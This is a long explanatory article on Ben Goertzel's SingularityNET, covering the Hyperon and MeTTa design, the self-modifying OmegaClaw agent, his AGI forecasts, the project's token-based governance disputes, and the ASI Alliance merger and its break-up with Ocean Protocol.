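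In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said that an economy of agents seemed fanciful when the project began, but everyone now accepts that AI agents will pay each other. He may well have been early rather than wrong, but changes in the technology have weakened the original argument. In 2017, a developer who wanted transcription, translation and conversation needed several programs. A large language model (LLM), a network trained to predict text, can now do much of this by itself. A developer who still hires three services is therefore more likely to do so for their price or special data than because no single program can do the job.

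The token's price is poor evidence of use. Mafrur cites research finding that most of the AI-related tokens it studied rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Peak gains exceeded 41% within two weeks, although ChatGPT did not run on any of the tokens' networks.

### Hyperon: many methods and one store of knowledge

Goertzel's team has been developing its own AGI software alongside the market since the project began. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the current version, also called OpenCog Hyperon, back to Webmind. Goertzel concluded from Webmind that the computers and networks of the 1990s could not support a mind made of scattered agents, the loose design that the marketplace later revived. He gave his next system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, a tighter structure. That structure continued through OpenCog to Hyperon, which is a rewrite of OpenCog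 almost from the ground up.

Hyperon's central part is the Atomspace, a store of facts, rules and programs linked in a graph. Several AI methods read from it and write to it. Suppose a neural network processes a photograph of a leaf and adds the fact `(shows Leaf12 rings)`. The Atomspace already contains `(sign-of rings blight)`. A reasoning program searches for a pair of entries that fits `(shows $leaf $mark)` and `(sign-of $mark $disease)`, where a dollar sign marks a blank to fill in. It finds a match and adds `(may-have Leaf12 blight)`. If the network gives the rings a 90% probability, and rings mean blight in 70% of cases, this inference alone supports blight at 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. A third program, which imitates evolution, might then try variations of the rule and keep those that best match what farmers later find.

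Programmers write such searches in MeTTa, a language the team designed for Hyperon. MeTTa programs are stored in the Atomspace in the same form as the facts, so a program can look up and change other programs or itself. Goertzel considers this important because he expects an AGI to improve its own code.

The hope is that the methods will achieve more by helping one another than they would separately, but they store knowledge in different forms. A neural network's knowledge is in its weights, and only its conclusions enter the Atomspace. When the reasoning program finds a mistake, it can delete the false conclusion, but the network will make the same mistake with the next leaf because its weights haven't changed.

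Goertzel is aware of this, and told Shapira that a real breakthrough to human-level AGI would probably require a change in how the neural network learns. Developers currently freeze a language model's weights after training, partly because a network that keeps learning tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. His team is working on predictive coding, a method in which each part of a network predicts the activity of other parts and corrects itself when the prediction fails. He hopes it will let the weights change during use. If it works, the reasoning program's correction could update the network itself. Academics had studied the method for years, but nobody had scaled it up.

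The project also wants Hyperon to run on its own blockchain, ASI:Chain. It is a blockDAG, in which a block can follow several others instead of just one, so many computers can add blocks at the same time. Developers could write smart contracts in MeTTa, so an AI program and the rules for paying it could share a language and a network.

### From the Lisbon alpha to OmegaClaw

According to the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, a group of blockchain projects that had merged their tokens, SingularityNET and its partners in the alliance released early versions of Hyperon and ASI:Chain in Lisbon on 13 November 2025. Hyperon Alpha 1 contained a faster Atomspace and the MeTTa language. The ASI:Chain release was a DevNet, a network where developers could open accounts, transfer test assets and try applications.

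When the ASI Alliance announced the two releases, it described the new Atomspace and MeTTa as extremely fast and scalable but gave no measurements. It said Hyperon was fast on "sparse, pattern-heavy tasks", where a program follows a few links through a large graph, and that later modules would have to handle denser workloads. Neural networks are a dense workload because nearly every number in a layer affects nearly every number in the next. Hyperon's *About MORK (MORKL and MM2)* describes the engine behind the speed, which keeps the graph in a computer's working memory. Its developers hope to make some tasks thousands or even millions of times faster. Such speedups would allow larger experiments, but would not show that the experiments lead to general intelligence.

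The two releases did not yet work together. A week after the launch, Sandra (2025), a user of the project's forum, asked whether developers could run Hyperon on the DevNet in some limited way, and the project answered "not yet". Goertzel confirmed in *DeAI After Mythos* that ASI:Chain was still in its DevNet phase in the spring of 2026. He told Shapira that it would launch around the end of the year.

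The most visible product of 2026 is OmegaClaw, an AI agent. It began when Goertzel saw OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a language model carry out tasks in a loop, and thought his team could write something more elegant in MeTTa. OmegaClaw puts a language model in a similar loop but records in an Atomspace what the agent did and why, along with what the user told it. It can also modify its own code. At first it did this while running, but the team later had it make a copy of itself and test each change on the copy.

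Goertzel said this was the first time in his AGI research that a system had shown far more ability than he thought he had put into it. He added that the difference might not show up on benchmarks. Much of the ability comes from the language model, which is not part of OmegaClaw. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the alliance member Fetch.ai, tells users to first obtain a key for an outside model service. A user can therefore run the open-source agent at home while the language model runs on a provider's servers.

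After the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco, Goertzel wrote in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that OmegaClaw was "not yet an AGI" and set out a plan to turn it into one. A group of OmegaClaw agents would read his research papers, build one of the mechanisms described there, test whether it helped, and keep it if it did before moving on to the next. While working out the details, he noticed that the team had no set of tests for this.

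The tests he proposes could at least show whether the methods help one another. To study two mechanisms, the agents would test the system with neither, with each alone, and with both. Suppose it scores 40 with neither, 46 with a new kind of memory, 44 with a new planner, and 58 with both. The separate gains add up to 10, but the joint gain is 18, so 8 points come from the combination. Goertzel's theory predicts results of this kind, and a long series of experiments without them would be evidence against it.

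Goertzel himself raises the objection that general intelligence may appear only when all the parts are in place, so that a system with 19 of 20 mechanisms looks no better than one with two. Step-by-step testing would then throw away parts that the finished mind needs, and testing every combination of 20 mechanisms is hardly practical, because there are 1,048,576. He answers that any worthwhile mechanism should improve some scores by itself, even if it makes others slightly worse. This is plausible, since people who lose one mental faculty usually keep many others, but he offers it as a general expectation about minds and has not yet tested it on Hyperon.

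For him to call it a success, the system's weakest abilities must improve, and the gains must hold up on fresh tests. One impressive demonstration would not be enough, nor would a higher average achieved with more hidden help from human programmers. He admits that the process could stall or that the mechanisms might not work together.

The plan also combines the market with Hyperon. Goertzel wants to connect many groups of agents, each group with a different owner, so that they can exchange code and advice. He writes that they could do this on the SingularityNET platform now and on ASI:Chain later, and he calls the result an emerging global brain. Such agents would be better suited to trade than the narrow services of 2017, because each would use a language model's general knowledge to decide whom to hire and for what.

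### Goertzel's forecasts and the models of late 2026

Around 2007 Goertzel gave several talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". The ten years ended in the year of the token sale. When Shapira brought this up, Goertzel replied that humanity had not really tried until ChatGPT led companies and governments to spend the money. He is right about the money, but the condition that we "really, really try" makes the forecast nearly impossible to refute.

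Goertzel's later forecasts have changed little. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027* reported that in 2024 he thought the first AGI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030 but could arrive in 2027. In 2026 he still named 2029, with 2027 and 2032 as plausible alternatives. He credits the 2029 date to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated it from the growth of computing power. Goertzel expects AGI to become far more capable than people within six to twelve months of its arrival, mainly by rewriting its own software.

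He has been less successful in predicting which systems would make the progress. Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no simple design centred on language models would achieve human-level AGI. According to IFLScience, he still did not think in 2024 that such models were the path to AGI, though he thought they could be a component of it. In the debate with Shapira, he said that they lack creativity and combine their training data in a shallow way.

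Since then the leading models have become much harder to describe that way. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, along with a steady stream of other mathematical results. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, but a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859 is difficult to dismiss as a shallow recombination of existing text.

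Goertzel could fairly reply that these are no longer plain language models. He pointed out to Shapira that systems that do well in mathematics pair a language model with a program that checks proofs, and that companies keep adding outside memory to their models. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar environments, when it ran with the standard software around it. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Memory evidently matters a great deal, as Goertzel has long argued, but OpenAI achieved this without an Atomspace or MeTTa, and Hyperon has no comparable score.

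Whether AGI has already arrived depends on the definition. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, replied that neither man had named a test. Without an agreed test, Goertzel's own forecast is also hard to check. In 1991 he defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, but he has since decided that a crisp definition is unnecessary. His date may be too late if AGI only has to do most intellectual work at an expert's level, but if it must keep learning as people do, the models of 2026 fall short because they stop learning once they are trained.

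The AGI Society also discussed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal OpenAI model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it. The society warned against crediting a single model with the work of several, which is reasonable when judging whether Astra is an AGI. But SingularityNET's founding idea was that the network as a whole would be intelligent, and on that view the two models' joint work counts fully towards the intelligence of the combined system. Their collaboration is a small example of AI systems dividing up a hard problem, inside one company.

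### Does the token add anything?

Mafrur doubts that projects like SingularityNET decentralise AI at all. Of the projects behind the ten AI tokens he compares, only Cortex, which has few users, runs its models entirely on a blockchain. The others run most or all of their AI on ordinary computers and use the blockchain for records and payments. He thinks many of them copy the structure of a centralised AI service and add a token for payment and voting. Customers have to manage a digital wallet and buy the token, and often get a slower service.

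Part of this criticism is mistaken, because a model that runs off the blockchain can still be decentralised. If a thousand people like Nadia each run a model on their own computer, those computers have no common owner. According to NuNet, a related project for sharing computing power, anyone can run a SingularityNET agent on a server, a home computer or even a robot. Moving the models onto the blockchain would also be very expensive. If 100 computers each had to repeat a calculation to confirm it, a job that costs one cent would cost a dollar.

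Mafrur's point about trust is harder to answer, since customers cannot tell whether Nadia ran the model she advertised. They could pay several providers for the same job and accept an answer only when the providers agree. That might work for labelling photographs, at several times the price, but not for summarising a lecture, because two good summaries will usually differ. In practice, customers rely on reputation and reviews.

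One of the project's arguments for the token is that programs can use it to pay each other tiny sums automatically, without bank accounts. Goertzel gave Shapira the example of a customer who pays $500 a month for an AI assistant. The system would convert the dollars into tokens, which the assistant would use to pay other agents for help. The customer would never need a wallet, which removes one of Mafrur's objections. Yet a digital dollar on the same blockchain would also allow tiny automatic payments, and its value would not swing from week to week. Customers would create demand for the token under this arrangement, but Goertzel's example doesn't show what they would gain from it.

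The token has been most clearly useful as a source of funds. SingularityNET kept some tokens back from the original sale, and Goertzel explained that it can use them to pay developers who write code for the platform. This helps an open-source project, but it depends on people continuing to buy the token.

ASI:Chain is a more direct answer to the off-chain criticism. Goertzel expects that people will be able to run AI processes on the chain itself, and the alliance promises records of who changed what, when and why. This could help a customer establish which program gave an answer, but not whether the answer was right. Repeating calculations takes extra computing, which would probably restrict on-chain AI to small or unusually important jobs. In *DeAI After Mythos* Goertzel warned his own side against calling such a system "provably secure". Engineers can prove certain properties of a well-defined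 core under stated assumptions, he wrote, but commercial systems often fail in the parts around it, such as wallets and key-management software.

More customers would strengthen SingularityNET's case more than a better blockchain would. Goertzel is setting up a venture, OpenBGI, to sell AI products to businesses, and he expects it to become the biggest user of SingularityNET's infrastructure. If he is right, the network he founded to serve everyone will have another of his organisations as its main customer.

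## Who governs SingularityNET: the foundation, token votes and an elected council

SingularityNET's founders promised that its users would one day run the network. An early explanation on Big Think described a network of AIs with no central controller, in which all participants would make decisions democratically. According to NuNet, SingularityNET hoped to become a "decentralized self-organizing cooperative" once it had matured. Until then, a foundation would manage it.

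SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, from the spring of 2024, is the fullest account of how far this handover got. Grace Rachmany and Daniel Ospina, two members of an elected Supervisory Council, wrote most of it with Elizabeth Cusma, from the council's task force, and Esther Galfalvi, from the foundation. Its many criticisms of the foundation are more credible because the foundation paid for the work and one of its staff helped write it, but the council members were also a party to the dispute they describe.

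### The votes in the white papers

*SingularityNET*, a summary of the white paper on a website about Cardano projects, describes a system that would count votes only from token holders whose reputation was above a set level. Bad ratings from customers could push a developer below that level. Major changes would need more votes than minor ones, and the foundation would also have to approve every change that the voters passed.

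The second white paper, from 2019, planned to give voters more to decide as the network aged. The Blueprint sets out the timetable, with one vote per token:

| Year | What token holders vote on | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Minor changes | 51% |
| 3 and 4 | Major changes | 51% |
| 5 | Major changes | 65% |

The two accounts differ on whether reputation counts in voting. According to *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024), SingularityNET was still working on reputation-based voting to replace a simple vote.

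Requiring a higher majority makes change harder, but does not necessarily make governance more democratic. If everyone votes, a holder with 36% of the tokens can block any major change under the 65% rule but not under the 51% rule. The higher threshold protects small holders from a hasty majority, but it also lets one large holder keep the existing arrangements in place.

Under the white paper's plan, the network would also set aside some of its tokens as "benefit tokens" to reward work that people judged good for humanity. Voters would receive benefit votes each month and use them to nominate and approve tasks, such as research into a disease. Any AI agent with a high enough rating could then earn benefit tokens by carrying out an approved task.

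The plan at least let token holders vote on what counted as "beneficial", though they might prefer a task that brought the network publicity to one that helped more people. The later plan for distributing new tokens gave the scheme no separate allocation. Its closest equivalent there is Deep Funding, a grants programme that pays for AI tools and AGI research without requiring a vote on whether they benefit humanity.

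### How reputation could change a result

Suppose an investment fund wants to raise the marketplace's fees. Nadia, who sells transcripts, and the radio station that buys them are both against it. The numbers are invented, and reputation runs from 0 to 1.

| Voter | Tokens | Reputation | Tokens × reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund (for) | 600 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Nadia (against) | 250 | 0.8 | 200 |
| Radio station (against) | 150 | 0.5 | 75 |

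With one vote per token, the fund wins by 600 to 400. If the network multiplies tokens by reputation, the fund loses by 275 to 180. The white paper instead uses a minimum reputation, and whoever sets that minimum can decide the result. With a minimum of 0.4, the fund's votes don't count and it loses by 400 to 0. With a minimum of 0.2, everyone's tokens count in full and the fund wins again.

Goertzel and other researchers at the foundation wanted reputation to replace money as the source of power. In *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (2022), Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues argue that voting by stake makes the rich richer and more powerful, and that even a decentralised AI system may end up serving a small group with the resources to control it. In their system, as in Heylighen's offer network, ratings from members with good reputations count for more. Recent ratings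 outweigh old ones, and people's ratings take precedence over those from AI systems. Anyone can inspect the ratings.

They tested several versions in a simulated market with 1,000 participants over six months. One participant in ten was a seller. Five percent of the sellers charged for fake services, and five percent of the buyers praised them. Every ten days the cheats abandoned their accounts and came back under new names.

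Without any reputation system, honest buyers lost 4.4% of their spending to the cheats. A basic system raised the loss slightly, to 4.7%, presumably because the fake praise attracted buyers. Giving more weight to the ratings of long-standing buyers cut the loss to 0.2%, because the cheats' accounts were always new. But when the cheats kept the same accounts for 182 days, this method only reduced the loss from 2.4% to 1.4%. This is a serious weakness for governing a network by reputation, because somebody who wants to take over the network can wait.

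Another version gave more weight to buyers who spent more. It did nearly as well against the ten-day cheats, with a loss of 0.3%, but it restores the influence of money that Kolonin and colleagues set out to remove. All these results concern fraud in a market, and the simulation did not include votes on how to run the market.

Deep Funding did weight votes by reputation. A software company, Photrek, calculated each person's score from their activity on the voting platform. The Blueprint objects that this favours people with plenty of spare time over busy experts. Active members can also use their extra weight to vote for their own proposals, and voting in each round earns them more weight for the next.

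### Who holds the keys

The foundation's plan for its second phase divides newly created tokens among several bodies. Token holders approved the plan in a non-binding vote.

| Body | What it does | Who decides | Share of every 1,000 new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | AGI research, marketplace, partnerships, overall strategy | Goertzel and the other managers | 500 |
| Deep Funding | Grants to developers and community projects | Token holders choose the projects; foundation staff set the total | 300 |
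| Supervisory Council | Advice on decentralisation | Three elected members, within a budget set by the foundation | 10 |
| Ambassador Program | Community work and publicity | Active members, with one vote each | 5 |

The other 185 tokens go to trading reserves, loyalty and staking rewards, a reputation fund and a related DAO.

Deep Funding began in mid-2022. Applicants propose projects, a group from the community screens the proposals, and token holders rate them. The programme uses a form of quadratic voting, which reduces the advantage of large holders. In a common version, votes grow with the square root of tokens, so 10,000 tokens give a holder 100 votes and 100 tokens give 10. Like a rule of one vote per person, quadratic voting fails if people can open extra accounts, since 10,000 tokens divided equally among 100 accounts carry 1,000 votes.

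Volunteers check whether each winner has reached its milestones, and the foundation then releases the money. Only about 100 wallets voted, and the Blueprint says most of them probably belonged to competing teams voting among themselves. Many of the developers who won grants never used SingularityNET's tools and usually took their projects elsewhere afterwards.

The Ambassador Program, which active token holders started in 2022, gives each qualifying member one vote, however many tokens they hold. Members can claim the right to make proposals and vote once they have taken part for at least 12 hours and spent at least 6 hours on completed tasks. Catalyst Swarm's *Summary of the Governance Framework* explains that the programme separates governance from token ownership to limit the influence of large holders. However, the programme receives only 0.5% of the new tokens, and its members have no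 rights within the foundation.

The community therefore has some say over 305 of every 1,000 new tokens, or about 30%. Its control is limited, because the foundation holds the keys to the wallets. The Ambassadors manage a quarterly allowance themselves, but the foundation decides whether to pay the next one. According to the Blueprint, the foundation could stop payments to many of these bodies immediately and to almost all of them within three months. The bodies also cannot vote with the tokens in their own allocations.

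The foundation also offered permanent jobs to its best volunteers and grant winners, who generally preferred a regular income to the uncertainty of the next funding round. This was good for them, but it meant that the most capable outsiders tended to join the organisation they might have held to account.

### How to tell whether a small group is in charge

The council defined decentralisation as involving more people in decisions while keeping those decisions effective. Its overall test was whether an organisation resists capture, meaning that it does useful work for everyone with an interest in it and no single group can draw outsized profit at the expense of the others.

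The Blueprint proposes to measure this by the number of people who take part in governance, the share of the budget that the community allocates, and the amount of development that moves from the foundation to grant holders. Another test is whether the separate bodies can act without the foundation's permission. The Blueprint acknowledges that these measures may not be enough. The number of participants is the weakest measure, since one large holder can still outvote many small ones.

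Turnout is more informative when compared with the number of proposals voters have to consider. The council wanted at least four voters for every proposal in a Deep Funding round, so 100 wallets would be enough for only 25 proposals.

The best tests in the document look for cases where the foundation did not get its way. They check whether an independent body has ever stopped a foundation project on ethical or safety grounds, whether anyone outside the foundation has decided at least one part of the strategy, and whether outsiders' proposals reach a vote of all token holders. SingularityNET failed all three in the spring of 2024, because no independent body could stop a project, strategy was fully centralised, and only the foundation could call a vote.

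These tests measure power more directly than attendance does, but they can mislead. A careful foundation might never propose anything that should be blocked, and an obstructive board could pass the first test by blocking harmless work.

### The council and the merger vote

In the spring of 2023, SingularityNET (2023) announced that it was moving towards a "Community DAO" and asked its members what they expected from a new Supervisory Council. After the discussions, the foundation wrote the call for candidates, set the budget and chose the voting method. Fewer than 100 token holders voted, rating each candidate from 1 to 5, and the ratings of those who held more tokens counted for more.

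At their first meeting, the three winners realised that they did not know why people had voted for them. The ballot ratings showed how much voters liked each candidate, but not what they wanted done. The council had no office systems or working procedures, so it spent its first weeks creating them. Its mandate ended on 31 May 2024, after about seven months, with no procedure for handing its work to a successor.

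The council publicly opposed the foundation in what the Blueprint's prologue calls a major vote. The prologue does not name the vote, but other passages leave little doubt that it was the one in April 2024 on merging SingularityNET's token with those of Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. The council had expressed concern that the merger would concentrate power. The foundation negotiated the deal in private, announced it and then asked token holders to vote yes or no. It planned to release the constitution of the combined body only after the vote. *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), on Fetch.ai's website, announced on 16 April that the holders had agreed.

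Five years after 2019, token holders were voting on major changes, as the white paper's timetable had planned, and a change needed 65% to pass. But in this vote they could not propose an alternative or amend the terms. According to the Blueprint, the foundation also held enough voting tokens to control the result of such votes. The Blueprint does not give the number or show that the foundation's tokens decided this vote.

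On 11 April, during the vote, Deep Funding participants met to discuss it. The notes of the DF Focus Group (2024) list no positive feelings about the process. People said the vote was rushed, the deal already seemed settled, and the whole thing was "decentralisation theatre". One feared that even a vote against the merger would help legitimise it. Others were more sympathetic. One supported the merger itself, another saw it as a chance to stop companies such as Microsoft from dominating AI, and a third thought that members of what was really a corporate structure should not expect to be informed. People who attend a meeting like this are likely to be the most engaged or the most annoyed, so the notes are better evidence of the complaints than of how many holders shared them.

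At the same meeting, someone criticised the council for publishing a joint statement with the foundation that promised further discussion of decentralisation, objecting that it had no mandate to do so. The objection was fair, because the council was trying to speak for the community without knowing why voters had elected it or having a reliable way to find out the community's opinions.

After the vote, the council members wondered how their dissent would affect their chances of future positions in the organisation. They had noticed that the foundation's employees never publicly contradicted its policies. That is normal in a company, but it meant that public disagreement had to come from people the foundation did not employ, most of whom depended on it for grants or allowances.

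Their most serious criticism was that SingularityNET was putting more and more money into development and infrastructure and "almost nothing towards ethics and safety". They gave no total for safety spending, but the details support the criticism. A global ethics initiative was still looking for funds and had no binding power. A framework for managing risks was at an early stage and had no practical influence. Nobody had to review the safety of the foundation's AGI research, the marketplace's services or the projects that won grants. They also doubted that anyone in the organisation had formal training in ethics.

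The council proposed that SingularityNET make AI security, safety and ethics its main focus for 2024 and 2025. It also wanted at least half of the paid staff to complete basic ethics training within 18 months. Such training might help staff notice a problem, but it would not address the larger gap, which was their lack of authority to stop a project.

### The foundation's case and the fate of the proposals

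The foundation said it wanted to hand over control of the community's wallets but also make sure people spent the money responsibly. It had good reason to be cautious, because the members of a DAO can vote to divide the treasury among themselves instead of funding the project. The Blueprint calls such raids common in the industry. Volunteers may also fund poor work, and a wallet that needs several signatures can delay everyone's pay if one signatory is away.

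The council accepted part of this argument. It recommended that the foundation keep developing Hyperon and the other core software for now, because Deep Funding was not ready to take over. It also thought an earlier handover of the treasury would have been premature, since the foundation had only recently documented how it managed the money. Rachmany praised the foundation for paying for the study at all.

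Commercial secrecy is a weaker defence of the merger vote, because it does not explain why token holders had to approve the merger before they saw its constitution. Companies can hardly negotiate in public, as the council acknowledged, so it was reasonable to keep the talks private, but the talks were over by the time of the vote.

One of the proposals could have addressed the foundation's concerns about money. Each body would hold its own wallet, but a smart contract would limit how much it could spend in a month or a quarter. If the Ambassadors had 120 tokens for the year and a limit of 10 a month, a bad decision in March could waste at most 10 tokens, and the foundation could not cut off the rest in April. The council also wanted a new four-member council with its own wallet and longer, overlapping terms, so that two experienced members would remain after each election. At the recommended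 minimum of $1,000 a day each for two days a week, the four members would cost about $416,000 a year.

The most ambitious proposal was a Strategy Assembly, based on the citizens' assemblies that some governments use. People from different parts of the community would hear from experts, discuss the organisation's priorities with the help of professional facilitators, and be paid for their time. This would have addressed the main complaint about the merger, which was that people could vote on a finished plan but had no part in making it.

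It is unclear whether the foundation ever held the assembly, elected the new council or adopted the spending limits. The council's recommendations were not binding, so the foundation did not have to follow them. The decision remained with the foundation after the merger. *Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Superintelligence Alliance* states that each foundation would remain a separate legal entity and keep its leadership and treasury.

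### People who hold no tokens

Even if every token holder had voted and the foundation had followed the result, most of the people AGI would affect would have had no say. The council argued that neither open-source code nor a blockchain can make up for this, because AGI will affect all of humanity.

There is a reasonable case for letting token holders decide. Anyone can buy a token, holders lose money if the project fails, and shareholders govern ordinary companies in much the same way. For decisions about marketplace fees or advertising, this seems fair enough, since holders and customers bear most of the consequences.

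Decisions about the safety of an AGI are different because much of the harm could fall on people who hold no tokens. Suppose holders vote on whether to delay a powerful system by six months for further tests. Someone with $10,000 in tokens might expect the delay to cost them $2,000. Someone with no tokens would share the danger of an early release but not the profit, and would have no vote. The holder also wants to avoid a disaster, but has a financial reason to accept more risk. According to the Blueprint, the wider community already cared more about money than about decentralisation.

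The cryptographer Ralph Merkle argues in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* that democracies let untrained citizens make complicated decisions because experts would decide in their own interest. The same objection applies to token holders and, to some extent, to the professional council that the Blueprint recommends, which would ideally consist of experts in law, governance and organisational design.

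One alternative in the Blueprint is to divide the votes among several groups. If token holders, contributors and the general public each had a third of the vote, someone with 60% of the tokens would control only 20% of the vote. But somebody would have to choose the groups and their shares, and find people who could legitimately vote on behalf of the public.

The proposed Strategy Assembly would not solve this problem, because its members would come from SingularityNET's own community. An assembly chosen at random from the general population would include people like the translator. A hundred people could not speak for everyone on Earth, but they would have no tokens to protect and would have time to study the question before deciding.

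Such an assembly would also need a power that the foundation could not ignore. The Blueprint suggests one in its section on managing the treasury, which describes a safety council with its own money that would have to review all code before release. If outsiders chose that council, people without tokens could delay a dangerous system, and the foundation could not stop them by withholding funds. But their power would end once the code was released as open source, because anyone could then copy it and run a version the council had never reviewed.

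## The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance: a merger of three projects and its break-up

In April 2024, SingularityNET's token holders approved a merger with Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, despite the dissent of their elected Supervisory Council. Fetch.ai, which Humayun Sheikh founded in 2017, builds software agents that act for their users. Ocean Protocol, whose founders include Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy, runs an exchange for data. The three projects hoped to offer a joint alternative to the large AI companies. Ocean left after eighteen months, and within a few weeks Fetch.ai sued it over tokens worth more than $100 million.

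### Three tokens and one price

The partners set out the terms on 27 March 2024 in *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024). They would keep Fetch.ai's token, FET, rename it ASI, and create 1.48 billion more tokens to exchange at fixed rates for SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN.

| Old token | New tokens for each old one | New tokens for the whole community | Share of the total |
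|---|---|---|---|
| FET | 1 | 1,153 million | 44% |
| AGIX | 0.433350 | 867 million | 33% |
| OCEAN | 0.433226 | 611 million | 23% |

Someone with 10,000 AGIX could therefore swap them for 4,333.5 FET. The swap goes through a bridge, a smart contract that takes in one token and pays out another. The bridge also ties the prices of AGIX and OCEAN to the price of FET, for as long as it is open and has enough FET to pay everyone. If FET trades at $2, 1,000 AGIX are worth $866.70 in FET. If they cost only $800 on the market, traders will buy them and swap them at a profit until the gap closes.

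The swap also diluted each holder's vote. A holder with 1% of all AGIX had 1% of the vote in SingularityNET, but would have 0.33% in the alliance. No single community had a majority of the new tokens, but any two together did.

Swaps began in July 2024, after a delay. They were voluntary, and the partners promised that holders could wait ten years. The new name never came into wide use. EconoTimes' *Bybit Lists FETUSDT Perpetual With Leverage Available Up to 75x* (2026) reports that the exchange Bybit listed a new contract on the token on 4 December 2026, still under the symbol FET.

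### Who voted

The three projects approved the merger in different ways. According to *Three-Body Problem* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Fetch.ai needed three votes of its token holders, one on the merger and one on each partner, while SingularityNET needed a supermajority in a single vote. Ocean held no token vote. A user's post on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance says this was because Ocean had already given up control over the creation of OCEAN tokens. That may explain why the swap needed no technical permission from OCEAN holders, but not why nobody asked them whether they wanted the price of their token to depend on FET.

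*What Caused the Fetch.ai-Ocean Protocol Dispute* (Tsentsura, 2025) is wrong about Ocean when it says that all three communities voted for the merger by wide margins. Neither Tsentsura nor Mayer Brown gives the turnout or the largest holders' share of the votes. A wide margin means little without those figures, especially at SingularityNET, where the foundation had enough tokens to decide such a vote alone.

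### A council with many vetoes

The founders ran the alliance through a council. Sheikh was chairman, Goertzel was chief executive, and Pon and McConaghy represented Ocean. The post on Binance lists Janet Adams of SingularityNET as a fifth member. The alliance had its own legal entity in Singapore, but each of the three foundations kept its staff, leaders and treasury.

Under the rules that Mayer Brown describes, the alliance needed two thirds of the council and a majority of the token holders' votes to admit a new project, create more tokens or amend its constitution. Each foundation then had to ratify the decision. The council had four members, so a measure needed three votes, and Pon and McConaghy could together block it even though Ocean's community had less than a quarter of the tokens. Ocean's foundation could also block it by refusing to ratify.

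It was therefore hard for the members to act together and easy for each to act alone. The law firm Mayer Brown compared the alliance to a joint venture between companies, which usually agree in advance how to break a deadlock. It warned that the council members had no fiduciary duty, or legal obligation, to put token holders' interests first. It also asked how the foundations would ratify anything after the merger, since the separate tokens that had identified each project's voters would be gone.

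In September 2024 a community vote approved the alliance's merger with CUDOS, a network that rents out computing power. According to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*, CUDOS holders received one FET for about 118 of their tokens after a 5% fee, and the merger added about 88.9 million FET to the supply.

### The reserve for Ocean's community

The dispute began over a reserve of OCEAN tokens that predated the alliance. In May 2023 Ocean created 719.1 million tokens, 51% of the total supply, and put them in a wallet that required several people's signatures. According to the ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, Ocean's technical note at the time earmarked them "for community incentives". The partners' joint Vision Paper of April 2024 said that around 700 million OCEAN would still go to these incentives after the merger.

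In June 2025 the group behind OceanDAO, the organisation in charge of the reserve, set up Ocean Expeditions, a legal entity in the Cayman Islands, and transferred the assets to it. Pon was its sole director, though he shared the keys to the wallet with others. On 1 July the keyholders swapped 661,218,319 OCEAN for FET. At the fixed rate, that comes to 286,456,967 FET, the amount given in the later lawsuit. Tsentsura dates the swap to July 2024, but Ocean's account and the lawsuit date it to 2025.

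Fetch.ai objects to what happened to the FET after the exchange, though nobody disputes the exchange rate. Bubblemaps (2025), a company that traces transfers between blockchain wallets, published an investigation in October. According to Unchained, it found that the 286 million FET were worth $191 million when the keyholders obtained them, and that by 14 October nearly 270 million, then worth about $120 million, had gone to Binance or to a firm that arranges large private trades.

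People usually send tokens to exchanges and trading firms to sell them. But the public record ends when tokens reach an exchange, and Tsentsura quotes Bubblemaps as saying that it could not confirm a sale. According to the alliance, Ocean said that Ocean Expeditions had raised about $22.4 million, less than a fifth of the $120 million. Either much of the FET was still unsold, or Ocean Expeditions had parted with it for far less than the market price. A court can demand the accounts of the exchange and the trading firm, which could settle the question.

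### The exit and the closed bridge

On 9 October 2025, Ocean withdrew its directors and resigned from the alliance with immediate effect. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, Ocean said that day that it wanted its own funding and control over its own token, and that it planned to use part of its profits to buy and destroy OCEAN, which would make the remaining tokens scarcer. By then, holders had swapped about 81% of all OCEAN for FET, and the community reserve made up well over half of that amount.

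At first, the alliance wrote on X that "transitions are natural" and that its technology would not suffer. But soon, in *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the remaining directors said that Ocean appeared to have broken its contract with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET. They suspended the bridge and asked lawyers whether the community could vote to destroy 110 million FET that had not yet gone into the bridge.

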